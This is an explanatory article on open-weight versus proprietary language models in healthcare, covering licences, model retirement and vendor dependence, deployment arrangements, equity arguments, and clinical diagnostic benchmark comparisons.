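# Open-weight and proprietary language models in healthcare: adaptation, control of deployment, and dependence on closed models

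## What is the difference between an open-weight and a proprietary medical language model?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text. After training on very large collections of writing, it can answer questions, summarise, translate, or turn a doctor's free-form notes into the fixed fields of a patient record. Medical interest in these programs grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, partly because they could help with paperwork. *The future landscape of large language models in medicine* (Clusmann, Kolbinger and colleagues, 2023) estimates that documentation and administration take up about a quarter of a clinician's working day. Hospitals and makers of medical software can now build on two kinds of model. They can download some models and run them on computers of their own choosing. Other models stay on the supplier's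 computers, and the hospital sends text there and gets text back.

The difference is who has the weights. A model splits the text it receives into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Those probabilities depend on the text so far, the architecture (the fixed plan of the calculation) and the *weights* (the numbers the model learned in training). During training, the developer adjusts the weights in many small steps, each of which makes the actual next token in a piece of text slightly more probable. *Inference* means running the trained model to produce output, which does not change the weights. People usually describe a model's size by its number of weights, also called parameters, so a "27B" model has about 27 billion.

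A *proprietary* or *closed* model is one whose weights stay with the supplier. Others can use it only as a service, through a chat page or an *API* (application programming interface), which lets a program send text to the model and receive the answer. An *open-weight* model is one whose weights others can download and run, though its training data is usually not released. Either kind can be "medical" in the strong sense that developers have trained it further on medical text and images, or in the weak sense that it is a general model that many hospitals use for medical work.

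### What a user can do with the weights

The weights of an open-weight model are a file that a hospital can copy and keep unchanged, so the model it tested in March is the same model two years later. The hospital can also run the model on a machine with no internet connection. A customer who uses a proprietary model through an API can do neither, and depends on the supplier to keep a given version in service.

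Anyone who has the weights can also inspect them. Researchers can measure activity inside the model as it runs, and can test it for bias without a supplier's filters in between. But the weights are billions of numbers rather than written rules, so a hospital that has them still cannot look up why the model suggested one drug over another.

Retraining is probably the more useful freedom. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a model on examples of a particular task or field, such as a hospital's own discharge letters. *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. It trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Suppose one layer of a model has a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Full fine-tuning adjusts all 16.8 million of its numbers. LoRA replaces W with W + BA and trains only B and A, where B has 4,096 rows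 and, say, 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together, B and A hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W. Some suppliers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service but do not give customers the resulting weights.

The owner of a copy can also reduce the memory the model needs through *quantisation*, which means storing each weight in fewer bits. Developers commonly use 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, so a model with 31 billion weights takes up about 62 gigabytes. According to the figures in Google's *Gemma 4* announcement, a model of that size fits on a single 80-gigabyte data-centre processor. At 4 bits per weight, the same model would take up roughly 16 gigabytes, small enough for a good desktop graphics card, but it might be less accurate.

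*Retrieval-augmented generation*, a common way of adapting a model, does not require access to the model's weights. A search program finds relevant documents, such as passages from a treatment guideline, and gives them to the model with the question. This works both through an API and on a hospital's own server.

### Open-weight is not the same as open-source

Strictly, an *open-source* model is one whose weights, code and training data (or a full account of them) are released under a licence that allows use and change. Few of the models in this debate qualify. Meta announced LLaMA 2 as open source in July 2023, but Fortune (2023) reported that its terms required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for a licence, and barred everyone from using the model to improve other language models. For the later Llama 4, the OSAI Index, a public register of how open AI models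 are, lists no datasheet describing the training data and notes that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, does not recognise the licence. Google's medical model MedGemma does not qualify either. According to the *MedGemma 1 model card*, Google trained it on a mix of public and private datasets, so outsiders cannot repeat the training.

Medical papers use "open-source" loosely. *A review for navigating the trade-offs* (Sugihara, Milosavljevic and colleagues, 2026) compares "open-source" models with proprietary ones for extracting information from clinical text, but the models it compares include Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, which are only open-weight. It is safest to read "open-source" in this literature as "open-weight" unless the paper shows that the training data are available.

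Without a model's training data, researchers can only check indirectly for *contamination*, the presence of test questions or their answers in that data. Contamination can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues (2026), in *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models*, tested fourteen models on 449 cardiology questions from a paywalled question bank. They searched Google for the first ten words of each question to check that it was not on the open web. They needed this indirect check for the open-weight models as much as for the closed ones. Part of their test was *zero-shot*, meaning the models got the task without worked examples or task-specific training.

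The same study shows that one supplier can offer both kinds of model. It lists Mistral Large 24.02, from the French company Mistral, as proprietary and Mistral Large 24.07, released five months later, as open-weight. Google describes its open Gemma models as a complement to its proprietary Gemini models. In October 2026, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open but not those of the more advanced Muse Wonder, as Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. A hospital that prefers open weights may therefore be unable to get its supplier's best model in that form.

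### The model families, 2023 to 2026

Meta released its first LLaMA model in February 2023 for research use only. LLaMA 2 followed in July and allowed commercial use, as SK Telecom's *Llama 2 Community License Guide* explains. It became a common starting point for medical work. The other well-known open-weight family of 2023 was Falcon, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Researchers measured both families against OpenAI's closed model, GPT-4. Academic groups soon trained LLaMA models further on medical text, producing PMC-LLaMA and Me LLaMA, among others. Chinese developers then became leaders in open-weight models. Alibaba's Qwen family reached its fourth generation in 2026, and DeepSeek's R1, with 671 billion parameters, scored highest in the cardiology study. Most clinical comparisons published so far cover models that their developers have since replaced.

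Google released its first MedGemma models, which are made for medicine, in May and July 2025. They have 4 and 27 billion parameters and are built on its general model Gemma 3. *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) announced the successor on 3 December 2026. *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet* (Faisal, 2026) describes its two sizes, both built on Gemma 4. The 26B model, intended for hospital servers and private clouds, has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion for any one token because it is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into parts of which only a few work at a time. All 25.2 billion must still fit in memory, so this design saves computing time more than memory. The other size, E4B (the E stands for "effective"), is for phones, tablets and laptops, and its compressed version takes up 4 to 5 gigabytes. Google has published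 no accuracy scores for the compressed version, so a clinic would have to test it before using it offline. Both sizes can also write database queries to fetch a patient's history and call other programs to calculate clinical scores, whereas the first MedGemma mostly answered questions.

### Where the model runs

Whether a model is open-weight and where it runs are separate choices, though people often speak of open-weight models as if they were local. Tarabanis and colleagues argue that open-weight models protect confidentiality because they can run offline, but in their own study they ran the models, including the open-weight ones, through Amazon's cloud services. They used examination questions and no patient data, so confidentiality was not at risk. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes both options for a single model, which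 customers can rent from companies such as Together AI and Fireworks AI or download and run on two linked desktop computers. A doctor who types a case into DeepSeek's public chatbot sends it to DeepSeek, even though anyone may download the model's weights.

Four arrangements cover most of what hospitals and their staff do. *On-premises* means run on computers that the hospital itself controls.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who sees the patient's text |
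|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | The supplier | The supplier, under its terms for the general public |
| Closed model under a hospital contract | The supplier, or a cloud company that hosts the model for it | Whoever runs the service, under the contract |
| Open-weight model rented in a cloud | The cloud company, and anyone else who has downloaded a copy | The cloud company, under its contract with the hospital |
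| Open-weight model on-premises | The hospital | The hospital |

"Sees" here means that the text passes through that party's computers. Whether the company stores the text or lets staff read it depends on the terms. US law calls such text *protected health information*, meaning health data that can be linked to an identifiable patient. A company that handles this data for an American hospital normally signs a "business associate" agreement, which binds it to protect the data. A staff member who pastes a letter into a public chatbot has no such agreement with the supplier. The first two rows of the table are therefore very different in practice, although the supplier may be running the same closed model in both.

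Most commercial products for hospitals are in the second row. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their general models (GPT, Claude and Gemini), and several companies sell finished health products. According to ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms of service, a "Business Associate and Healthcare Addendum" governs the use of OpenAI's product, ChatGPT for Healthcare. The terms bar customers from using it to analyse medical images, heart tracings or genomic sequences, so the contract restricts how the hospital uses the product as well as protecting the hospital's data. Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare in January 2026. Microsoft's Dragon Copilot, launched in 2025, drafts notes from a recorded consultation, and OpenEvidence answers clinical questions for health professionals.

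### What the licences allow

A hospital that downloads a model's weights also accepts a licence. The most permissive licences in common use are MIT and Apache 2.0. Both let anyone use, change, share and sell the material, provided copies keep the licence and copyright notices. Apache 2.0 also expressly grants patent rights and requires changed files to be marked as such. DeepSeek released R1 under MIT. Google chose Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4, as did Meta for Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that Davison (2026) reported on in August in *Meta launches open AI model*.

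Meta's Llama licence is free of charge but has more conditions. The *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) keeps the 700-million-user clause, which is unlikely to affect any hospital, but other clauses could. A developer who distributes a product containing the model must display "Built with Llama", and a user who breaks the terms can lose the licence and must then delete the model. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids the unlicensed practice of medicine. It also denies companies based in the European Union the rights to any Llama 4 model that handles images as well as text, though they may use a finished product that someone else has built on one. A private hospital group in Germany could therefore buy such a product but not run the model itself. Meta has since changed little in these older texts. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) shows that an August 2026 revision of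 the Llama 3 licence altered only web addresses. Muse Spark Open has a new licence, with what Meta calls "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use it for free, so a hospital or software company would need to check whether it qualifies.

The *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024), which cover Google's MedGemma, go further. They oblige anyone who distributes the model or an adapted version to seek any regulatory authorisation the law requires. They also prohibit any use that could lead a regulator to treat Google as the manufacturer of a medical device. If Google reasonably concludes that a regulator is likely to take that view, it may end the agreement even if the user has broken no rule, and the user must then delete every copy, including adapted versions. The accompanying *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bars automated decisions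 that affect people's rights or well-being in healthcare, and Google reserves the right to update the policy.

Faisal reports that MedGemma 2 also comes under these terms, and that users must accept them before downloading it from Hugging Face, the main public library of models. Gemma 4, the general model on which MedGemma 2 is built, is available under Apache 2.0 instead. A developer who wants to avoid Google's medical terms can start from Gemma 4, but then has to do the medical training that Google has already done for MedGemma 2.

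## What does a hospital risk by depending on a closed model, and do open weights remove the risk?

Google's terms for MedGemma let the company end a hospital's right to use the model, but the hospital would still have its copy of the model until the hospital deleted it. A hospital that uses a closed model has no copy, so software built on the model stops working if the supplier withdraws it. Health care faced this kind of dependence before language models arrived. *Assessing the research landscape and clinical utility of large language models* reports that Amazon stopped supporting outside developers' privacy-compliant health software for its Alexa voice assistant in 2022, partly because of rising costs.

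### The proposal for a health-care consortium

Toma and colleagues (2023) argued against closed models in the *Nature* article *Generative AI could revolutionize health care*, when hospitals were only starting to adopt them. They began by describing how fast adoption was happening. That year Microsoft and Epic, a major maker of patient-record software, had started working together on language models, with early projects at the University of California San Diego and Stanford. Google had signed partnerships with the Mayo Clinic and others, and Amazon had launched a service for clinical notes.

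Toma and colleagues next pointed to the secrecy around closed models. People who use a closed model through an API often do not know which model they are using, what text the supplier trained it on, or whether the supplier has changed it since their last request. This makes it hard for a hospital to judge the product. The supplier may also alter the model or take it offline once it stops making money. In March 2023 OpenAI had promised to keep each version available for three months, but Toma and colleagues could not tell what other suppliers intended.

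Toma and colleagues also argued that a company's need for profit conflicts with a health service's need for stability. Their example was Babylon Health, a British company that combined AI with online medical care. Investors valued it at more than $4 billion in 2021, but two of its American subsidiaries filed for bankruptcy protection in August 2023. From these arguments, they concluded that medicine could quickly come to depend on tools it does not control.

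The Babylon example is the weakest part of the argument because Babylon sold a whole clinical service, which patients would have lost even if the software had been open. The concern about secrecy still holds, but the one about sudden withdrawal has become somewhat weaker since 2023, because the large suppliers now publish retirement dates and keep most versions available for a year or more.

Toma and colleagues wanted health institutions to form a consortium with researchers, clinicians, patients and willing companies, pooling money and expertise. The consortium would train an open base model on public data or, to save money, improve a company's existing open model. Each member would fine-tune its own copy on patient records that never left the institution, and share what it learned with the others. Members would test the models at many sites and connect them to existing record systems. Later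 they might share patient data, if they found a safe way, or use federated learning, in which institutions train a common model without exchanging their records.

They named two open models, Meta's original LLaMA and Mistral 7B, as encouraging signs. The original LLaMA was a poor fit for their purpose because Meta's terms limited it to research, and they did not mention LLaMA 2, which was already available without that restriction.

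Public health systems could afford to train a model together, but the consortium would have to spend the money again every year or two to keep up. Toma and colleagues cited an estimate of $4.6 million for the computing behind GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, and compared it with projected savings from AI of $200 billion to $360 billion a year in American health care. That comparison is of limited use because the savings would be spread over thousands of organisations and GPT-3 was already well behind the best models. *Open-Source Large Language Models and AI Health Equity* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent training costs of about $60 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 and $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3. The DeepSeek figure covers only processor rental for the training itself, not salaries or earlier experiments. By the time Toma and colleagues wrote, Britain's National Health Service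 had allocated more than £123 million to developing and evaluating AI.

### What a closed supplier offers in return

Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Implementing large language models in healthcare* that closed models are easy to deploy but carry privacy risks and leave the hospital dependent on a vendor. They wrote that open models on local hardware are easier to customise but require money and technical skill. They recommended balancing the two approaches, with clinicians, researchers and companies working together.

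Many hospitals lack the technical skill to run a model themselves. *Economics and Equity of Large Language Models* argues for managed cloud services because the hospital pays for what it uses, avoids a large initial investment, can stop if a project fails, and needs fewer specialists. Cloud companies rent out open-weight models in the same way, so this is an argument for managed hosting more than for closed weights. A stronger reason to choose a closed supplier is how well its model performs. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Chat did better than the open-weight models tested at detecting whether the text of radiology reports denied a finding.

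Customers of a closed supplier also get better models over time without buying new machines, and the supplier's engineers deal with faults and security holes. Suppliers retire old models partly to make these improvements possible. Anthropic, for example, says it does so to free up capacity for new models.

A good contract can reduce a hospital's dependence on a closed model. *Artificial intelligence in orthopaedics should be built with surgeons* argues that the size of a model matters less than who controls its updates, meaning who can retrain it on local results, audit its failures and stop using it when it drifts. The article recommends that the purchase contract cover access to local performance figures, documentation of versions, responsibility for retraining, and criteria agreed in advance for suspending the model or reverting to an earlier version. A large hospital group may be able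 to get such terms from a company that sells finished medical software. It is less likely to get them from OpenAI or Google, whose model retirement dates apply to every customer.

### Retirement, and how often a hospital would have to revalidate

The most predictable risk of depending on a closed model is that its vendor will retire it. This has already happened to MedLM, a closed model tuned for health care that Google released on 13 December 2023, according to its documentation. Access would end on 29 September 2025, less than two years after the launch, according to a reply in the thread *Using MedLM with google-genai lib* on Google's developer forum. The harm to patients was probably small, because Google's *MedLM model card* barred customers from using the model for diagnosis, treatment or direct patient care. Administrative work was allowed, and Tech Observer reported that the American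 hospital chain HCA Healthcare used MedLM for documentation in emergency departments.

General models are retired sooner. According to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. For most current models, it also gives a date before which it will not retire them, usually a year after launch. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or legal compliance requires faster action. But on 14 October 2026 it gave three months' notice that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027.

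Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud and retires them on its own timetable. Its policy is to retire a model 18 months after launch, with no extensions, and to make the replacement available for testing about 90 days before the retirement date. However, the schedule Microsoft published in mid-2026 allows only 12 months for several recent GPT versions.

| Model and service | Released | Withdrawn, or due to be | Time in service |
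|---|---|---|---|
| MedLM, Google | 13 December 2023 | 29 September 2025 | 21 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |
| GPT-5, OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-5, Microsoft | 7 August 2025 | 6 February 2027 | 18 months |
| GPT-5.5, Microsoft | 24 April 2026 | 23 April 2027 | 12 months |

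A replacement model can answer the same question differently, so the hospital has to test it before using it. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, recommends that laboratories record the exact version they validated and reassess performance after any substantial update.

Under Anthropic's timetable, a hospital that adopts each new Claude model on the day of its release and keeps it until it retires gets 12 to 14 months from each. Over five years it would validate one model at the start and four replacements. Few hospitals could move that quickly. If a hospital instead uses Claude Opus 4.5 until it retires on 22 January 2027 and then switches to the recommended replacement, Opus 5.5, Anthropic guarantees the new model only until 22 September 2027, eight months later. Hospitals can therefore expect to revalidate about once a year, and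 sometimes sooner, with as little as two months between the notice and the deadline. Each use needs its own test, because a model that summarises letters well may still be bad at coding diagnoses.

When Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026, it automatically moved customers' standard deployments to GPT-5.1. Customers can turn off automatic upgrades, but their software then stops working on the retirement date. That is probably the safer setting for clinical software, because staff will notice that a tool has stopped but may not notice a change of model.

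### Changes of terms and price

A supplier can also change what customers may do with a model that stays in service. OpenAI used to let any customer fine-tune some of its models. On 7 May 2026 it closed this service to organisations that had never used it, and on 6 January 2027 it will stop existing customers from starting new training jobs. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires the base model. A hospital that adapted one of these models to its own discharge letters can keep using it until then, but if the letters change after 6 January, the hospital cannot repeat the training, nor can it take the adapted weights elsewhere.

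Some changes are smaller and more technical. In October 2026 Anthropic removed the "temperature" setting from the newest version of its API. This setting controls how random the choice of each token is, and developers often lower it to make answers more consistent. Software that still sends the setting to the new version gets an error.

Prices can also rise, though for plain text the effect may be small. In June 2025 Google doubled the input price of its Gemini 2.5 Flash model, from $0.15 to $0.30 per million tokens. It also set a single output price of $2.50 per million tokens, where customers who did not use the model's reasoning mode had paid $0.60. If a hospital used the model without reasoning to sort 1,000 letters a day, with 2,000 tokens in and 300 out for each, its daily bill would have nearly tripled from $0.48 to $1.35, which is still trivial. A price rise for a finished product,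 such as a note-writing service that charges for each doctor, would matter much more, and the hospital could not avoid it just by switching the underlying model.

### Outages, blocked regions and failed suppliers

On 10 June 2025 a fault at OpenAI disrupted ChatGPT and the company's API for several hours. A clinic that used the API to draft notes would have had to write them by hand during the outage. Such an outage is tolerable if staff still know how to do the task and the hospital has planned for it. A hospital's own server can also fail, perhaps more often, but the failure affects only that hospital. Wu and colleagues argue that many separate local installations reduce the risk that one provider's failure or error reaches everyone.

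Location and ownership can also decide who gets access. Wu and colleagues note that some leading companies block internet addresses from certain countries and may refuse payment cards from them. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by firms from countries it does not serve, including China, wherever those companies operate. A hospital group in Europe with a Chinese majority owner could have lost access under that rule.

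Smaller suppliers may close. Woebot Health, whose chatbot offered exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, shut down its app on 30 June 2025. Most of the chatbot's replies were scripted, so this was not the failure of a large language model, but many hospitals buy from companies of about this size that build products on someone else's model. If such a company failed, open weights would not help much, because the hospital would still lose the program that connects the model to its records.

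### A government order to stop

A government caused the most abrupt loss of access in health care so far. On Friday 27 February 2026, after Anthropic and the US Defense Department had failed to agree on how freely the military could use the company's models, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using them. His order allowed six months to phase them out, according to FedScoop. But the Department of Health and Human Services disabled Claude the following Monday and told employees to move their work to other approved tools, according to an internal email reported by the news site NOTUS. Thousands of employees had only a few hours to save their chats and code.

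The department oversees the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices. Fierce Biotech asked how the ban would affect the FDA's work but had received no answer when it published *HHS bans Claude AI tool*. The State Department and the Treasury also stopped using Anthropic's products that Monday, according to Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute*. Later that week, the Pentagon formally labelled the company a supply chain risk. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) explained that this could force other government contractors to stop using Claude as well.

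The case is useful for planning because none of these orders applied to hospitals in general or had anything to do with medicine. Two months' notice of retirement gives a hospital some time to test a replacement, whereas many of the health department's staff had a few hours. The agencies that coped best presumably already had a second approved tool, and a hospital could prepare similarly by validating a model from another supplier in advance. This requires more testing, but it works whether the main model is open or closed.

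### Keeping a downloaded model in service

Downloaded weights avoid several of these problems. The supplier cannot retire a copy on a hospital's server, change how it works or raise its price, and the model keeps running if the supplier goes bankrupt. Some licences can end, including those for Llama and MedGemma, but the supplier would then have to enforce the termination. Models under MIT or Apache 2.0 carry little of this risk.

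A hospital gets less of this protection if it rents an open-weight model in a cloud. Microsoft scheduled its hosted copy of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model for retirement on 13 June 2026 and its copy of the original DeepSeek-R1 for 13 August 2026. A customer that relied on either had to move, just like a customer of GPT-4o, but could take the same weights to another cloud company or to its own machines. It would still need to check the results, since another host may run the model with different settings or quantisation, but it would not have to start again with an unfamiliar model.

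The harder problem is that a model on a hospital's server becomes outdated as new drugs and viruses appear and guidelines change. Toma and colleagues raised this problem for language models in general, and it applies equally to open and closed ones. Retrieval-augmented generation helps because the hospital can add a new guideline to the documents that the model receives, but it does not improve the model's reasoning or fix its other weaknesses.

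Performance can also decline when the model stays the same. *Validation is not enough* followed clinical AI systems in routine use and found that all of them moved materially away from their performance at validation, although their parameters and purpose had not changed. The cause was changes in the hospital's workflows, documentation and data. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a broader study by Vela and colleagues, who found that performance degraded over time in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields. The article cautions that this figure does not predict how many medical products will decline. Both studies cover AI models generally, and a language model that reads free text may degrade faster or more slowly. But a hospital could easily change such a model's performance without noticing, for example by introducing a new template for its discharge letters.

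A hospital that freezes a model still has to test it from time to time, but it can choose when, and it does not have to switch models in the same month that it finds a problem. Delaying an upgrade can also mean missing improvements. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* compared open models from different release periods and found that later groups generally scored higher on average, though models within each period varied a lot. A hospital that kept its 2023 model to avoid revalidation would probably be using a much worse model than its neighbours. Because a newer release is not reliably better, the paper recommends that hospitals freeze the version they use and re-evaluate before any upgrade.

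### Open models for poorer health systems

For hospitals that cannot get or afford closed models, open weights may be the only practical choice. Wu and colleagues argue this on grounds of equity. They compare closed and open models on types of service, access, quality and cost, and conclude that open models favour low- and middle-income countries and remote areas. A hospital can adapt an open model to local needs, run it without a foreign payment card and keep patient data local. Hundreds of hospitals in China announced local installations within months of DeepSeek's releases in early 2025. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a study from Kenya, reports that most of the models it tested send data to outside servers, while MedGemma is light enough that it could run on modest local hardware.

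The argument is sound for access to the weights, but Wu and colleagues take it too far. Part of their evidence is DeepSeek's free website and cheap API, which are hosted services that DeepSeek could restrict or reprice like any closed supplier. Wu and colleagues also put the minimum cost of installing the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 at $1 million, before staff and upkeep. The version that runs on a phone is a separate, much weaker model with 1.5 billion parameters, which DeepSeek trained to imitate the large one. A rural clinic and a university hospital could both say they use DeepSeek and have very different tools. Wu and colleagues accept that differences in hardware could preserve or even widen existing inequalities.

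### The few companies that release weights

A hospital that wants to replace its frozen model depends on developers to keep releasing new ones. Using a public catalogue kept at Stanford, Xu, Ding and Bu (2025), in *Position*, counted 201 language models available as of April 2024, of which 147 were open and 54 closed. Open models had multiplied since Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, while the number of closed ones had grown steadily.

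These totals make the supply look more varied than it is. Much of the growth came from groups fine-tuning existing models, as Stanford did when it made Alpaca from LLaMA. If Meta had kept LLaMA closed, the models built on it would not exist. Universities and public institutes made up 41 of the 115 organisations in the survey, but Xu and colleagues concluded that large technology companies and start-ups drove the training of both kinds of model.

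Researchers have also relied heavily on closed models. Xu and colleagues searched for scientific papers published up to June 2024 that named specific models in the title or abstract, and found 6,198. About 48% named only closed models, 37% only open ones and 15% both. Among the 404 medical papers, those on closed models focused more on radiology and imaging, while those on open models focused more on mental health and conversation with patients. Xu and colleagues attribute the preference for closed models to better performance and easy access through web pages and APIs, but they counted papers without testing models, so they cannot show how much each reason mattered. Their data also end before DeepSeek-R1 appeared, and the balance may have shifted since.

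A more recent list suggests that large new models still come from only a few organizations. Wu and colleagues listed 14 major open releases between February 2024 and August 2025, all from nine companies: Google, Mistral, Databricks, Nvidia, Meta, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Alibaba and OpenAI. None came from a health system or a consortium of the kind that Toma and colleagues had proposed. A hospital that uses open weights therefore still depends on technology companies for its next model, though not for the one it already has.

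Meta and Google were both still releasing model weights in late 2026, though not those of their most advanced models. Either company could stop at any time, and hospitals would have no contract requiring it to continue. Existing models would still work but would fall further behind newer ones each year.

Three of the nine companies are Chinese, which adds political risk on both sides. In February 2025 the Australian government ordered its federal departments, including the health department, to remove DeepSeek's products and apps from their systems. The order did not cover public hospitals, which the states run. The usual worry about DeepSeek is that its app sends data to China, which cannot happen when a hospital runs the weights on a machine with no outside connection. But a procurement rule that bans a company by name may still cover that use. The hospital would then have a working model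 that its staff may not use, like the American health department with Claude.

The Chinese government could also restrict supply. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases, so hospitals abroad could keep using the DeepSeek and Qwen models they have downloaded. New open-source exports would need a license through a simplified process. If the final rules keep that arrangement, the effect on hospitals should be small, but the Chinese government would have to approve each new Chinese model before a foreign hospital could download it.

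## Do open-weight models perform as well on clinical tasks?

In 2023, open-weight models were far behind proprietary ones on general tests. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, compared models on four such tests, scoring each relative to the best result of its era, which counted as 100. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 75.7 and the largest LLaMA 2 model averaged 39.9, and OpenAI was already selling a better model, GPT-4. Open-weight models did not pass GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. That December, DeepSeek-V3 scored 94.1, just behind the 95.5 of OpenAI's newer GPT-4o.

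Doctors who tried open models on medical work in those years also had the impression that they were weaker than closed models, and this impression lasted for a while after the general scores had converged. The first well-known medical comparison to contradict it came out in March 2025.

### Difficult diagnoses from published cases

In *Comparison of Frontier Open-Source and Proprietary Large Language Models for Complex Diagnoses*, Buckley, Crowe and colleagues (2025) asked the open model Llama 3.1 405B to list possible diagnoses for 70 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Massachusetts General Hospital series. Two doctors scored each list from 0 to 5. Llama's list included the right diagnosis in 49 cases (70%), and GPT-4's had included it in 45 (64%). Llama's first suggestion was right in 29 cases and GPT-4's in 26. The researchers had started from the view that open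 models had generally done worse than proprietary ones.

The gap of six percentage points amounts to four of the 70 cases. With so few cases, each percentage has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points, so Llama's true rate could be anywhere from 59% to 81% and GPT-4's from 53% to 75%. Because both models answered the same cases, comparing these heavily overlapping ranges is not quite the right test. Cases that both models got right or both got wrong don't help to tell the models apart.

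Buckley and colleagues therefore used McNemar's test, which counts only the cases that one model got right and the other got wrong. If Llama alone was right in 11 cases and GPT-4 alone in 7, that would produce the four-case gap and the published P value of about .35. With that P value, two equally good models would show a gap at least this large about a third of the time. On the same split, the true difference could lie between about 6 points in GPT-4's favour and about 17 in Llama's. The study found no evidence that Llama was worse, but it had too few cases to show that the two were equal.

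The scoring also adds some uncertainty. Buckley and colleagues took GPT-4's results from a study published in 2023 rather than running the model again. The two reviewers in that study initially gave different scores in 24 of the 70 cases, many more than the four cases that separate the models. The measure is also generous. In a case of neurosyphilis, GPT-4 got full marks for a list of twelve diseases with syphilis in tenth place, which would have left a doctor with most of the diagnostic work still to do.

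To check whether Llama had memorised the published answers, Buckley and colleagues added 22 cases that appeared after its training data ended in December 2023. Llama's list included the right diagnosis in 16 of them (73%, with a margin of error of about 19 percentage points). This is some evidence that Llama was not just recalling answers, but it does not show which model is better, because they did not run GPT-4 on these cases.

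GPT-4 dates from March 2023, so it was two years old when the comparison appeared, and OpenAI had long since released better models. The study supports the conclusion that a hospital could by then download a model about as good at this task as the best closed model of two years earlier. The finding was useful to hospitals that could not send data to a supplier, but it did not show that open models had caught up with the closed models then on sale.

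### Working up a patient step by step

Diagnosing from a published case summary is easier than diagnosing a real patient because someone has already picked out the relevant facts. Researchers have tried to make tests more realistic by using MIMIC-IV, a public collection of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025) tested how well models could diagnose patients from these records in a single step. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was right in 76.8% of cases, GPT-4o in 72.1%, and GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in 68.3%. The 8.5-point gap between Claude and GPT-OSS is larger than the margins of error, but the 3.8-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-OSS may not be.

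The strongest result for open models so far comes from Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (*Nature Medicine*, 15 September 2026). They built an *agent*, a program in which a language model works through several steps and decides at each one what to do next. They adapted it from MIRA, a system that did at least as well as two groups of physicians on similar cases, according to *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*.

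Their agent plays the doctor, while a second copy of the language model plays the patient and answers questions using the complaint and history in the real record. The agent can also ask for the physical examination, blood and urine tests, microbiology results and radiology reports, all as text. It has ten turns to reach a single diagnosis and explain its reasoning. The main test had 551 cases, each with one of seven conditions: appendicitis, cholecystitis, diverticulitis, pancreatitis, pneumonia, pulmonary embolism or urinary tract infection.

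Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues tested the same agent with different language models. It diagnosed 90.0% of cases correctly with Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-3.5 and 90.7% with OpenAI's closed GPT-5.2. The difference is about four cases out of 551, well within the margin of error. Other open models scored lower, with GLM-5 at 89.7%, the smaller GLM-4.5-Air at 88.4% and GPT-OSS at 85.3%. GPT-OSS got about 30 more diagnoses wrong than GPT-5.2, so the choice among open models mattered more here than the choice between the best open model and the closed one.

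This is a better comparison than the one with GPT-4, because the test is larger, the models are closer in age and the task has more steps, but it is still narrow. GPT-5.2 was no longer OpenAI's newest model when the study appeared, since GPT-5.5 had been released in April 2026. Another language model judged whether each diagnosis matched the hospital's label, and a panel of physicians agreed with it in 167 of the 181 cases they checked. The disagreement rate of about 8% is larger than the gap between Qwen-3.5 and GPT-5.2, though the disagreements probably affected both models similarly.

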